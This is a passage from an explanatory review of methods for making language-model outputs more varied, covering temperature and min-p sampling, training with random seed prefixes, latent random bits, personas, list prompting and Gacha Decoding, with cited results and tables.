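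Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, so random pairs of answers to different requests, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2, are a poor baseline for judging a score of 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured same-request pairs with different ideas, using answers from 43 of the original models. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in general still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

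The disagreement extends to the original study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues described the answers to a request for a metaphor about time as two visual clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the comparisons, 90 percent of the original answers used the river, only 3 percent used weaving, and the rest were spread across many rarer images. Among answers from 15 newer models, 80 percent used the river. The answers are still repetitive, but alternatives exist at low probability, which matters for any attempt to bring them out. It is unclear how much of this concentration is peculiar to models, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and nobody has a matched set of human answers.

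### Why more heat costs coherence

Raising the temperature can produce those rarer answers, but it affects every token, and only a few tokens decide the idea. In a story, these include the tokens that name the heroine or say what she has lost. Most other tokens complete a word, follow the grammar or repeat a fact that the story has already established, and a surprising choice there is usually a mistake.

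Mistakes also add up. Suppose each token in a 200-token answer has one chance in a thousand of being nonsense. Then 82 percent of answers contain no nonsense. If a higher temperature raises the chance to three in a hundred, only about one answer in 440 contains none.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of how temperature changes the probabilities of single tokens. In a sentence about a battle, where many continuations would fit, the six words the paper lists hold 94 percent of the probability at temperature 1 and 35 percent at temperature 3. In a sentence defining a rainbow by the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, the same increase in temperature lowers the probability of "light" from 98 percent to 34 percent. A writer who raises the temperature to get the first change also gets the second, which is unwanted.

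Their benchmark results follow the same pattern. With no tokens excluded from sampling, Mistral 7B, a small open model, solved 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems at temperature 0.7, 17.5 percent at temperature 1, and none at 1.5. Each solution takes several steps, and one bad token can ruin all the steps after it.

Extra randomness may also change the wording but not the idea, so that sixteen stories share hardly any phrases but have the same plot. In the story-writing test of Karouzos and colleagues, a measure of variety in phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

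### Min-p and the dispute over it

A decoder could avoid some of this damage by allowing surprises only where the model is unsure. Top-p does so to a degree, but at a high temperature the probabilities are so flat that it lets in many bad tokens. Nguyen and colleagues proposed *min-p* sampling, which ties the cutoff to the most probable token. If that token has probability $p_{\max}$, the decoder keeps token $i$ only when

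$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \cdot p_{\max},$$

with $p_{\text{base}}$ usually between 0.05 and 0.1. It then samples from the remaining tokens, as top-p does. In terms of the model's scores, the rule keeps every token within $T \ln(1/p_{\text{base}})$ of the top score. With $p_{\text{base}} = 0.1$, the limit is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 4.6 at temperature 2. Osric's score is 3.5 below Clara's, so the rule excludes him at temperature 1 and admits him at temperature 2. In the rainbow sentence at temperature 3, only "light" and "sunlight" survive, with 81 and 19 percent.

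On GSM8K at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B scored 18.4 percent with min-p and 0.7 percent with top-p. At temperature 1 the scores were closer, 30.9 percent with min-p and 27.7 with top-p. At 0.7 top-p was slightly ahead with 36.1 percent, the best score any method reached. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 24.6 percent at temperature 3, while top-p scored below 1 percent. But guessing among GPQA's four options gives 25 percent, so the min-p score mostly shows that the model could still name an option. Nguyen and colleagues also had 54 people rate sets of stories, and concluded that min-p beat top-p in quality and diversity.

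Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the data and disputed nearly all of this. The published human study had left out the ratings for plain sampling with no truncation, a third of the total. When these were included, the three methods were hard to tell apart. The researchers made 12 comparisons between min-p and the other methods in the setting meant to give diverse output. Five favoured min-p at the usual level of significance, but only one did after a correction for multiple comparisons. More raters said they preferred plain sampling than min-p.

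They also reran GSM8K on models from four families, at 31 temperatures and with several cutoffs for each truncation method. A method with more settings has more chances of a lucky high score, so they compared the best results from equal numbers of settings. Min-p did about as well as the others. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the prompt format was wrong for some models, they ran the test again, and min-p came out ahead on 2 of 12 models.

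Nguyen and colleagues ran a new human study and interpreted it as support for their method, min-p. The critics' interpretation is that min-p outscored the other samplers only at high temperatures, where its own quality and diversity scores were lower than at milder settings. They accept that it may help at high temperatures and that new evidence could change their conclusion. On present evidence, min-p limits the damage from a high temperature for someone who has already chosen one, but there is only weak evidence that it gives better or more varied writing than an ordinary sampler at an ordinary temperature.

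Min-p doesn't eliminate repetition either. Jiang and colleagues tried it at temperature 2 and found fewer near-identical answers, but 61 percent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. A truncation rule can only remove options, so it doesn't change how the model ranks the ones that remain.

### What training can restore

Olmo 3 gives some evidence that different training can widen a distribution that earlier training narrowed. Fine-tuning for the Instruct version started from the already narrowed Think model and used more varied sources, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. Preference training then removed much of the variety, and Instruct finished with slightly less than Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data changes when the loss happens and how sharply, but may not change how much variety is lost in the end.

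RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93 percent of its variety. But its variants solved only 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think.

Changing the training objective may do more. Preference training commonly uses reverse KL divergence, $\sum_i q_i \log_2 (q_i/p_i)$, to limit how far the model may drift, where $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ the model's. Suppose the target gives Clara and Ingrid half each, and the model always answers Clara. The reverse divergence is only 1 bit. Forward KL divergence swaps $p$ and $q$, and is infinite here because the model gives Ingrid no probability. Training with the forward version therefore heavily penalizes dropping an answer. Other proposals keep entropy above a minimum during reinforcement learning, or reward answers that are both good and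 unusual. Karouzos and colleagues think changes of this kind are needed to raise the final level of variety, but they did not test them.

Such training would work well with sampling, because the decoder could find several good ideas with reasonable probability at an ordinary temperature. But only people who can train the model can use this approach. Jiang and colleagues favour it partly because users would get variety by default. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the hivemind study tested no change in training, and that rewording the prompt is easier and already has some effect. They reworded the metaphor request in five ways, for example by asking the model to avoid what most language models would write. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose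 only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

Wu and Farnia propose another fix that doesn't change the model. The program samples several answers to each prompt, then gives more weight to the unusual ones while staying as close as it can to the original proportions. This can make a rare answer more common, but only if the answer appears at least once among the samples, so the method can't help when all hundred samples are "Marcus".

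## Training a model to turn meaningless seeds into varied answers

Training can also move the random choice from the decoder to the input. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Vaishnavh Nagarajan, Chen Wu, Charles Ding and Aditi Raghunathan put a string of random letters, unrelated to the example, in front of every training example. Given new strings after training, the models produced varied answers even under greedy decoding.

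A model without this training needs instructions for using the letters, such as those in one prompt from *String Seed of Thought* (2025). In this training, the model has to learn from the examples alone how to use them.

### Tasks with answers a program can check

Originality is hard to measure in stories or jokes, because people disagree about what is new and nobody can compare an answer with all of a large model's training data. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore invented four small tasks in which a program can check every answer. In each task, the model is given many examples of one kind of item and must then produce more, with no question to respond to.

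The simplest task, *sibling discovery*, imitates wordplay. The riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." works because one word is connected to both shoes and spies. In the task, five parents have 500 children each, and a valid answer gives two children of the same parent, followed by that parent. The model has to infer which children belong to which parent from 50,000 examples, then produce some of the more than half a million valid pairs that were not among them.

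The score, called algorithmic creativity, is the number of different answers that are valid and absent from the training data, divided by the total number of answers. Suppose parent X has children a, b, c and d, parent Y has e, f, g and h, and the training data contain "a b X", "c d X", "e f Y" and "g h Y". A model then writes eight answers.

| Answer | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| b c X | yes |
| e h Y | yes |
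| b c X | no, a repeat |
| a b X | no, copied from training |
| g h Y | no, copied from training |
| a e X | no, e belongs to Y |
| c f Y | no, c belongs to X |
| X a b | no, wrong order |

Two of the eight count, so the score is 0.25.

The parent comes last in each answer, but the easiest way to build an answer is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. A model that did this would need to learn only which child belongs to which parent, or 2,500 facts. Ordinary training doesn't teach this method, because both children are already in the model's input by the time it has to predict the parent. The model can look the parent up, so it gets no practice in choosing one beforehand. It must then learn which children can follow which others, and there are about 1.25 million such ordered pairs. When Nagarajan and colleagues put the parent first in the training examples, ordinary training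 did better, as this account predicts.

*Triangle discovery* uses a network of 999 points. The training data include some of its triangles and many of its single links, and a valid answer names three points that are all linked to one another. In *circle construction*, the answer is a scrambled list of links between nine points, which must form one closed loop when reordered. *Line construction* is the same, except that the links must form an open chain. In both construction tasks, an answer counts as new only if it scrambles the links in a new way, so renaming the points isn't enough.

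### What the seeds changed

Nagarajan and colleagues trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma and an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 on these tasks. They compared a random seed prefix, normally ten capital letters, with a prefix of "pause" tokens and with no prefix. Pause tokens give the model extra computation before it answers, but they add no randomness because they are the same every time.

Without a seed, greedy decoding always gives the same answer, so across Gemma's 1,024 test answers it can score at most one in 1,024. With seeds, greedy decoding scored far higher, and on GPT-2 it roughly matched ordinary sampling without a seed. Both models scored best with seeds. The difference was very large on Gemma, where sampling with no prefix or with pause tokens scored almost nothing. Many of those answers were valid, but the model kept repeating the same one.

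Longer seeds also raised the score. GPT-2 improved when seeds went from four letters to ten, even though four letters already allow 457,000 different strings and a thousand such seeds would include only about one repeat. The extra letters must therefore help in some way other than preventing repeats.

On sibling discovery, the small model improved because its answers were more varied, but it copied its training data about as often as before. The paper's other proposal, the "look before you leap" of the title, reduced copying. It partly trains the model to predict the whole answer at once, with placeholders in place of the earlier tokens. This raised Gemma's score on the sibling and triangle tasks nearly fivefold, with seeds used throughout.

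Under that training, the seed is the only clue to which example the model should produce, so the model can succeed only by memorizing the arbitrary pairings. It memorized them perfectly, reproducing the paired example for every seed in the training data. When given a new seed, it usually wrote something new.

### Why might it work?

Nothing in the training data connects the letters with the answers, so it is odd that new letters lead to valid answers. Nagarajan writes "We don't know why" in slides titled *Roll the dice and look before you leap*. The paper offers two conjectures about why seeds might beat sampling.

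One possible explanation is that seeds reduce the model's work at each step. With a fixed prompt, the probabilities for the first token of a sibling answer must cover all 2,500 children, and at later steps the model must still allow for every answer that remains possible. The decoder then picks one token and discards the rest. The researchers' plain-language summary of *Roll the dice & look before you leap* calls this "too much wasted work". If each answer has its own seed, the model has to compute only that answer.

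The other conjecture is that a seed helps when choices depend on one another. The links of a circle must form a closed loop, so the first few restrict the last few. A sampling decoder picks the early links before the later ones are chosen. If the seed determines all the links together, the model can make them fit from the start.

For two of the small model's results, the advantage of seeds seems to come from top-k truncation. GPT-2 was running with $k = 50$, the software's default. With a fixed prompt, this limits the start of every sibling answer to the same 50 tokens, although there are 2,500 children to choose from. A new seed can change which 50 tokens rank highest. On the sibling and triangle tasks, seeds beat plain sampling on GPT-2 only when top-k was on. An independent reproduction by Vansh Bansal helped uncover this.

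Top-k can't explain the other results, because the circle and line tasks use only 15 labels, fewer than the top-k limit, and Gemma ran without top-k. But Gemma collapsed onto one answer when trained without seeds, while the much smaller GPT-2 gave varied answers under sampling without a seed, so the tasks themselves don't cause the collapse. Something evidently went wrong in Gemma's training without seeds, and the seeds' advantage there may come partly from preventing this failure. That would be useful, but it is a different benefit from improving on a sampler that already works.

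Seeds also didn't help a diffusion model on sibling discovery. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps, 128 in this case. It too has to assign probabilities to many possible answers at once, so the first conjecture seems to predict that seeds would help. The result fits the second conjecture better, since that one concerns models that learn to predict one token at a time.

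The one test on ordinary text was also negative. Nagarajan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to summarise news articles with ten-letter seeds, and the summaries became no more varied. They suggest that summarising leaves too little freedom, which is reasonable, since good summaries of the same article can't differ much. Even so, the evidence for seed-conditioning comes only from four artificial tasks. The method also requires training the whole model for it, whereas changing the temperature requires no training.

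### Seeds with a learned meaning

Older generative models, such as variational autoencoders, also start from random input, but they learn during training which random input should go with which example. Nagarajan's slides list learning the seeds as future work. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) does something similar for language models, but with a different aim.

Fleuret's argument starts with a *latent variable*, a hidden choice that shapes a text without appearing in it. One example is whether a film review will be favourable or hostile. An ordinary model makes this choice only through the words it picks, each of which shifts the odds that the review will be favourable.

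A coin shows why that can be harder. Flip a fair coin once to get $Z$, which is 0 or 1. Then write a long sequence in which each digit copies $Z$, except that it is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. A program that has $Z$ needs no other information, because the next digit is 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$ if $Z = 1$ and $\epsilon$ otherwise. A program without $Z$ must estimate it from the digits so far. If there have been $d$ more ones than zeros, the probability that $Z = 1$ is

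$$q = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\right)^{d}},$$

and the next digit is 1 with probability $(1-\epsilon)\,q + \epsilon\,(1-q)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the digits 1, 0, 1, this gives 0.82, compared with 0.9 for a program that has $Z = 1$. Both programs produce the same sequences equally often, as Kuhn's theorem leads one to expect. But the second has to revise its estimate at every step, and a model that learns only an approximation may go astray after a few misleading tokens.

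The Free Transformer is an ordinary language model with random bits added halfway through its layers, 16 for each token. During training, an extra layer called the encoder reads the complete text and chooses bits that help the model predict it. During generation, the software draws the bits at random. Training has to limit how much information the bits carry. Otherwise the encoder would copy the whole text into them, and the model would fail once the bits were random.

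A toy experiment shows what a model learns to encode in the bits. Each training text was a row of 64 underscores, with a block of eight identical letters at a random place and scattered exclamation marks. Fleuret generated several texts from the same bits. With an allowance of 1/64 of a bit per token, the block appeared anywhere, so the model was ignoring the bits. With 1/8 of a bit, the block stayed in nearly the same place while the exclamation marks moved. With a full bit, the exclamation marks mostly stayed in place too, and with eight bits the output was garbled. At the middle settings, the bits fixed the main choice, the block's position, before the model began to write. Nagarajan and colleagues conjecture that their seeds do the same, but their scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

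Fleuret also trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, at half a bit per token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Ordinary model | Free Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 26.8 | 29.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.1 | 33.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.7 | 74.8 |
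| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 47.3 | 46.3 |

The extra layer adds about 3 percent to the computation, and Fleuret kept training settings tuned for the ordinary model, so the comparison is not biased towards the new design. The gains are still uncertain. In shorter training runs, the CommonsenseQA score was 35.6 for the ordinary model, 29.2 with a quarter of a bit, 45.0 with half a bit and 34.6 with a full bit. These swings suggest that a difference of a few points between two runs could be luck.

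These tests measure accuracy, and the decoder can still use sampling noise in addition to the random bits. The Free Transformer results therefore support the idea that an early random choice makes the rest of the text easier to compute, but they don't show that answers become more varied. *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a related family of models, in which hidden "thought vectors" guide the decoder and a fast learning process fits these vectors to each text.

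### Labels for strategies

Two of the researchers who developed seed-conditioning later tried prefixes that have a meaning from the start. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) label each training example with the method that produced it. When the model makes many attempts at a problem, the software gives half of them one label and half the other.

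Suppose one method solves a certain problem with probability $p_1$ per attempt and another with probability $p_2$. If the software splits $k$ attempts evenly, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p_1)^{k/2}(1-p_2)^{k/2}.$$

Suppose the first method succeeds on 30 percent of attempts, the second never succeeds, and the model gets ten attempts. Splitting them evenly, five to each method, succeeds 83 percent of the time. Choosing a method at random for each attempt, with equal probability, succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the even split gains little over random choice. But if the model uses one method for all ten attempts at a problem, and that method is the right one half the time, its chance of success falls to 49 percent.

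Wu and colleagues found that trained models do lean this way. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and trained models on solutions from two search procedures, one that follows a single line of play as far as it will go and one that explores all lines in parallel. On many puzzles the model used one procedure for most of its attempts, and balancing the two kinds of solution in the training data did not raise its success rate. Training a separate model on each procedure and dividing the attempts between them raised success over 1,024 attempts by up to 8 percent, and by up to 20 percent on puzzles that only one procedure could usually solve. A single model with labels also beat ordinary training at most sizes.

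They also sorted the training examples into two groups at random, the closest they came to a meaningless seed, though it had only two possible values. Random grouping sometimes helped, but no better than grouping by procedure. Arbitrary groups may therefore have some value, although this test measured how many puzzles were solved, not how varied the answers were.

The training method also worked on real mathematics. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on solutions labelled by which of two teacher models wrote them, did as well on a competition test with 256 attempts as an ordinary model did with 1,024. When the solution method for each example isn't recorded, Wu and colleagues group the examples by how each would change the model's parameters in training. This grouping separated the two teachers' solutions almost perfectly, and it improved results on a general set of mathematics problems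 by up to 10 percent.

In an invited talk, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, Raghunathan presents repeated attempts and open-ended writing as suffering from the same loss of diversity. The remedies are less alike, because mode-conditioning relies on labels that stand for real differences rather than on meaningless letters, and the decoder still samples within each label. Mode-conditioning shows that software outside the model can usefully choose the strategy, which is separate from the claim about meaningless letters.

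### Noise in other places

Random input can also go into the model's internal calculations. Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026), in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, did this without training the model, to get varied Arabic stories for children's reading tests. The stories must use simple vocabulary and at most 60 words, so a decoder that picks unlikely words soon breaks the rules. Their most successful method adds small random numbers to the model's internal state after most layers, for every new token. The noise is strongest at the start of the story and then fades, so it can affect the plot without spoiling the ending.

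Across five models with at most 9 billion parameters, this method gave more varied stories with little loss of quality, and the reading level stayed low. Raising the temperature to 1.8 made the language harder and reduced several models to incoherent or repetitive text. This agrees with the seed-conditioning work in suggesting that randomness inside a model can do less damage than randomness at its output. But 1.8 is a very high temperature, and Khalid and colleagues compared it only with 1.0, so a moderate temperature might have done nearly as well. Their method also draws new noise for every token and keeps the decoder's sampling, so it doesn't test whether one seed can determine an idea in advance.

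In *Noise Your Prompt*, Jung (2026) trained diffusion models that turn tokens into continuous numbers, adding noise to the prompt in most training examples but not when the model was in use. In one test, the model had to complete a ten-by-ten chessboard with queens so that none attacked another. Over twenty attempts per puzzle, the share of all valid solutions that the model found rose from 51 to 74 percent. Success on hard sudoku puzzles rose from 4 to 25 percent, but open-ended dialogue did not improve.

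This only appears to conflict with the failure of seeds on a diffusion model. Jung's prompts contain the clues to the puzzle, and when the trained model generates answers, their variety still comes from the random starting point of the diffusion process. The noise in training keeps the model from depending too heavily on exact clues, so the result provides little evidence about whether a random prefix can replace sampling.

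Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, come closest to the original idea in form, since they start a model's output with one random token, but they do it for a different purpose. They want to correct facts stored in a model without harming its other abilities, which requires a broad sample of the text it can produce. When started in the usual way, with a beginning-of-text marker, the models tended to open like a chatbot, with "Certainly!" or "Sure!". Starting with a random token produced general prose, program code and mathematics, and corrections based on this sample did less damage.

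Kwon and colleagues did not train the models to use the random token, and they generated the rest of the text by ordinary sampling. A combined score for successful corrections and preserved abilities fell from 1.09 with one random token to 1.05 with four, while the usual start scored 1.01. Without training, a model treats the prefix as the beginning of a document, and four unrelated tokens are a poor beginning. Longer seeds helped in the experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues, presumably because the models had learned in training that the seed's letters were not part of the text.

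## Random strings, personas and dice in the prompt

The random prefixes in the last section worked because training had prepared the models to use them. Without that training, the prompt can explain what a random item is for, or the item can be meaningful on its own, like a persona. Both approaches work on commercial models whose vendors fix the temperature, provided the model follows instructions well.

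### A string the model writes itself

Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba of Sakana AI asked GPT-4o 1,000 times to choose heads with probability 30 percent and tails with probability 70 percent. It chose tails every time. This failure is common, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) studies it. In one of the study's prompts, a model is told that it gave the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs.

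Misaki and Akiba's remedy, *String Seed of Thought*, is an instruction to write a random-looking string first and then compute the choice from it. When the options are equally likely, models usually add up the characters' codes (the standard numbers computers use for them) and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. Suppose the options are Clara (0), Thomas (1), Ingrid (2) and Osric (3), and the model writes "Kq7x". The codes are 75, 113, 55 and 120, which sum to 363. Dividing by 4 leaves 3, so the answer is Osric. If the last character had been "y", with code 121, the sum would have been 364 and the answer Clara.

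Unequal odds need a finer scale, such as 0 to 99. In one published answer to the 30/70 request, DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons at length before answering, wrote a string of 31 characters. For each character, it multiplied a running number by 256, added the character's code and kept the last two digits. It had assigned 0 to 29 to heads and the rest to tails. It correctly calculated the final number as 29, so it answered heads.

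GPT-4o gave tails nearly all the probability, so sampling that one token produced no variety. The method helps because the model gives no character in a random-looking string such a high probability. Each character adds a little randomness, and the sum combines it.

Misaki and Akiba prove that this can work even when the characters are biased. If the model draws each character independently, the remainders approach equal frequency exponentially fast as the string gets longer, provided most characters are not too biased. For example, a coin flip can be decided by whether the sum of the character codes is odd or even. If each code is odd with probability 0.6, the sum of four codes is even with probability 0.5008. Even if each code is odd with probability 0.9, the sum of 24 codes is even with probability 0.5024. A second theorem lets each character depend on the earlier ones, as happens when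 a language model writes them, but it requires a more complicated calculation than a sum. Both theorems assume the arithmetic is done correctly.

The table shows what percentage of 100 answers would have to change to match the requested frequencies. Even an ordinary random number generator would be off by a few points in only 100 draws. In the last column, one option should come up 36 percent of the time and eight others 8 percent each.

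| | Fair coin | 30/70 coin | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 16.6 | 30.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o, with string | 8.2 | 10.8 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain request | 25.2 | 26.2 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with string | 6.3 | 4.3 | 13.7 |
| Random number generator | 4.9 | 4.0 | 12.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 comes close to the generator, but its accuracy depends on the length of the string. On the nine-option task, its error was 44.6 points with 8 characters, 14.1 with 24, and 26.4 with 128, where the longer calculation probably led to more mistakes. Small models often get the arithmetic wrong, and one with 1.7 billion parameters did much worse on the fair coin task with a string than without one.

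A model can also take a shortcut by using only the first character of its string. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, began 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7. In 50 of its answers, it used only the first character. That character was a 7 in 45 cases, and 43 of those 45 answers were tails.

Rock-paper-scissors tests whether the choices are unpredictable as well as balanced. Misaki and Akiba had a model play 100 games against each of ten programs built to exploit patterns. The programs could see every earlier move, but the model could see none. With the string, the model's average score was near zero, which is the expected score for a perfectly random player. It scored lower when told to play a random strategy without a string, and it lost consistently when told only to vary its moves.

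### Where the string gets its randomness

A string that the model writes itself acts as a conditioning seed for everything after it, but the model generates that string by ordinary sampling. Under greedy decoding, identical calls would produce the same string and the same answer, apart from any numerical nondeterminism. The method therefore still depends on sampling noise, though it makes better use of it.

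One of Misaki and Akiba's experiments is consistent with this, even though a model at temperature zero wrote a series of 100 strings that became more complex the longer it reasoned. Each new request included the earlier strings, so the inputs were different. A complex string can still be the same every time for the same input.

If the surrounding software generates the string and puts it in the prompt, the randomness no longer depends on the decoder. Misaki and Akiba compared the two versions on NoveltyBench, a set of questions that each have many good answers, such as naming a horse or writing a fable. DeepSeek-R1 answered each of 100 questions eight times, and a classifier counted how many of the eight answers were substantially different.

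| Method | Different answers out of 8 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a unique answer, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Same request, temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| String from outside | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Self-written string | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The usefulness score adds up the quality of the answers that are new. The outside string gave most of the gain in variety. Raising the temperature gave more than half of that gain, with slightly higher usefulness than either string. Misaki and Akiba suggest that a single outside string makes it harder for the model to use randomness several times within one answer. A fourth approach, letting the model call a random number tool, scored 5.72, partly because the model often called the tool incorrectly.

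On creative requests, the model usually drew up a template and used different parts of the string to fill it in. Asked for a fable about a lemur and a light bulb, DeepSeek-R1 added the codes of the first five characters, divided the sum by 3 and got a remainder of 0, which stood for an urban alley. It used the next five characters to make the lemur philosophical, and later groups to make the bulb flicker and have the lemur mistake it for a dying star. The model wrote the list of settings, chose the numbering and did the arithmetic in one reply, so it could have adjusted the list to fit a story it already favored. Misaki and Akiba warn that unless the prompt makes the model write out its calculation, it may invent one and ignore the string.

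### Personas

A persona requires no arithmetic because it shifts the model's scores directly, as the trawler captain did. In 2024, Ge and colleagues proposed creating synthetic data with Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas. But many personas, like the Leeds dentist, may leave the model's most likely answer unchanged, so the number of personas is a poor guide to the number of different answers.

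Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Gacha Decoding* while testing their own method. They drew personas from a collection of synthetic Americans and never used the same one twice for a request. The prompt told the model to write the answer as the persona, and to let the persona guide real choices as well as vocabulary. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of different answers. It is 1 if all the answers are the same and equals the number of answers if none resembles another.

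Personas raised the score from 1.84 to 5.54 on everyday open-ended requests to Claude Opus 4.8, with 256 answers each, but only from 1.94 to 3.22 on GPT-5.5. These scores count only answers whose quality was at least 95 percent of the average for direct sampling on the same request.

How the personas are written also matters. *Persona Generators* (2026) used automated search to improve a program that writes personas, then had the personas tell jokes. When simpler methods wrote the personas, the jokes clustered around a few themes, such as skeletons, atoms and a snail visiting a car dealership. The jokes from the improved program's personas were more varied.

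The effect on quality depends on the model. With personas, the share of Opus stories that met the quality standard rose from 80 to 84 percent, but the share for Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, fell from 89 to 48 percent.

Personas also work through stereotypes. The captain persona produced the name Ingrid because the model associates Norwegian ships with Norwegian names. In the same way, the model might make every farmer plain-spoken and every teenager flippant, so that answers differ between personas but are predictable within each one. This does little harm when a novelist wants names, but it is a serious flaw if a researcher treats the answers as the views of real farmers and teenagers. A persona can also have unintended effects, such as changing whether the model refuses a request.

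### Asking for many answers at once

The simplest way to get variety is *list prompting*, which asks for several different answers in one reply and needs no random item. When the model writes the fifth answer, the first four are in its input, so it can avoid them. Even a greedy decoder can therefore produce a varied list.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, also ask the model to give a probability for each answer. They argue that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar text. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters favoured those to which a base model assigned higher probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues show that, among equally good answers, training on such ratings raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than one and then rescales the results to sum to one. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature.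 With a power of 2, Clara's 64 percent would become 87 percent.

One way to get more varied output is to ask a model for a distribution of answers rather than a single answer. The argument is that if training has pushed a request for one joke towards the most typical joke, a request for a distribution of jokes should bring out the most typical distribution, which is closer to what the base model learned. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states came close to the frequencies in a large body of training text. In creative writing, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests.

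The benefit of the probabilities is less clear. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request to list answers, on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 69 percent of the possibilities under the original Verbalized Sampling prompt and 68 percent under a plain list request in the same position. Wording the plain request as part of the user's prompt raised coverage to 90 percent, so the form of the prompt mattered far more than the probabilities. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, plain lists gave more variety than Verbalized Sampling on chat and images, but often less on stories.

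Geng and colleagues tuned the list length because quality falls and repeats appear when a list gets too long. They settled on 32 answers per reply for chat and 8 for stories. Getting 256 answers therefore requires several lists, which differ from one another only because of sampling noise.

### Planning with dice

Another approach is to vary a short plan and have the model write an answer from each version. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) had a model produce twenty outlines in one reply, each with four to six keywords for things like tone, format and point of view. A separate call then turned each outline into an answer. For stories by GPT-5-mini, a judge model rated the differences between answers at 8.7 out of 10, compared with 5.0 for direct sampling. With one outline held fixed, answers were more predictable than under direct sampling, but the full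 set was more varied. The trawler captain similarly made one name certain while adding a new name to the overall mix.

Gacha Decoding goes further by building each plan from a series of random choices. The name comes from Japanese vending machines that dispense random toys. Suppose a user asks for a short horror story about a Singapore apartment building.

1. The model lists up to four questions that the request leaves open, such as who tells the story or what haunts the building. Simple questions come first, and the model doesn't answer any of them yet.
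2. The model lists at least 32 possible answers to the first question.
3. A random number generator outside the model picks one, with equal probability for each.
4. The model sees the result and lists options for the next question that fit with it. The generator picks again, and so on through the questions.
5. The model proposes eight overall approaches that fit all the choices, and the generator picks one.
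6. A fresh call receives the request and the finished plan, and writes the story. If a choice conflicts with the request, the model must drop the choice.

For stories, this allows at least $32^4 \times 8$ (about 8.4 million) different sequences of choices, though many would lead to similar stories. On this request, Gacha Decoding produced several second-person stories, while none of the other methods produced any in 256 attempts.

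A plan contains about 23 bits of randomness, equivalent to 23 fair coin flips. The 24-character strings that Geng and colleagues supplied in their own test of string prompting contain about 150 bits. The strings still produced much less variety, because the model has to work out how to use a random character but can directly follow an instruction such as "told by a building inspector".

The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 with 256 answers per request. Variety is the Vendi score of the answers that met the quality standard.

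| Method | Chat: variety | Chat: met standard (%) | Stories: variety | Stories: met standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 79.5 | 11.84 | 97.8 |
| List prompting | 7.87 | 88.7 | 5.65 | 19.0 |
| Personas | 5.54 | 93.8 | 8.37 | 83.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.10 | 95.4 | 6.91 | 46.8 |
| String from outside | 2.89 | 97.7 | 6.14 | 97.0 |
| Direct sampling | 1.84 | 94.8 | 5.53 | 79.5 |

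Gacha Decoding also came first on the other models and on prompts for generating images. Geng and colleagues report an improvement of up to 2.4 times over the best earlier method. On chat, they treat personas as the best earlier method because they class list prompting as a baseline. The improvement over list prompting there is about 1.7 times.

On chat, a fifth of the Gacha answers failed the quality standard, compared with a twentieth under direct sampling. Someone who uses every answer without checking will get more variety but also more answers that don't do what the user asked. The Gacha stories didn't fail more often, and the judge model rated them higher on average than the direct ones.

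### Why the dice have to be outside the model

Geng and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These scores are for Opus with 128 answers per request.

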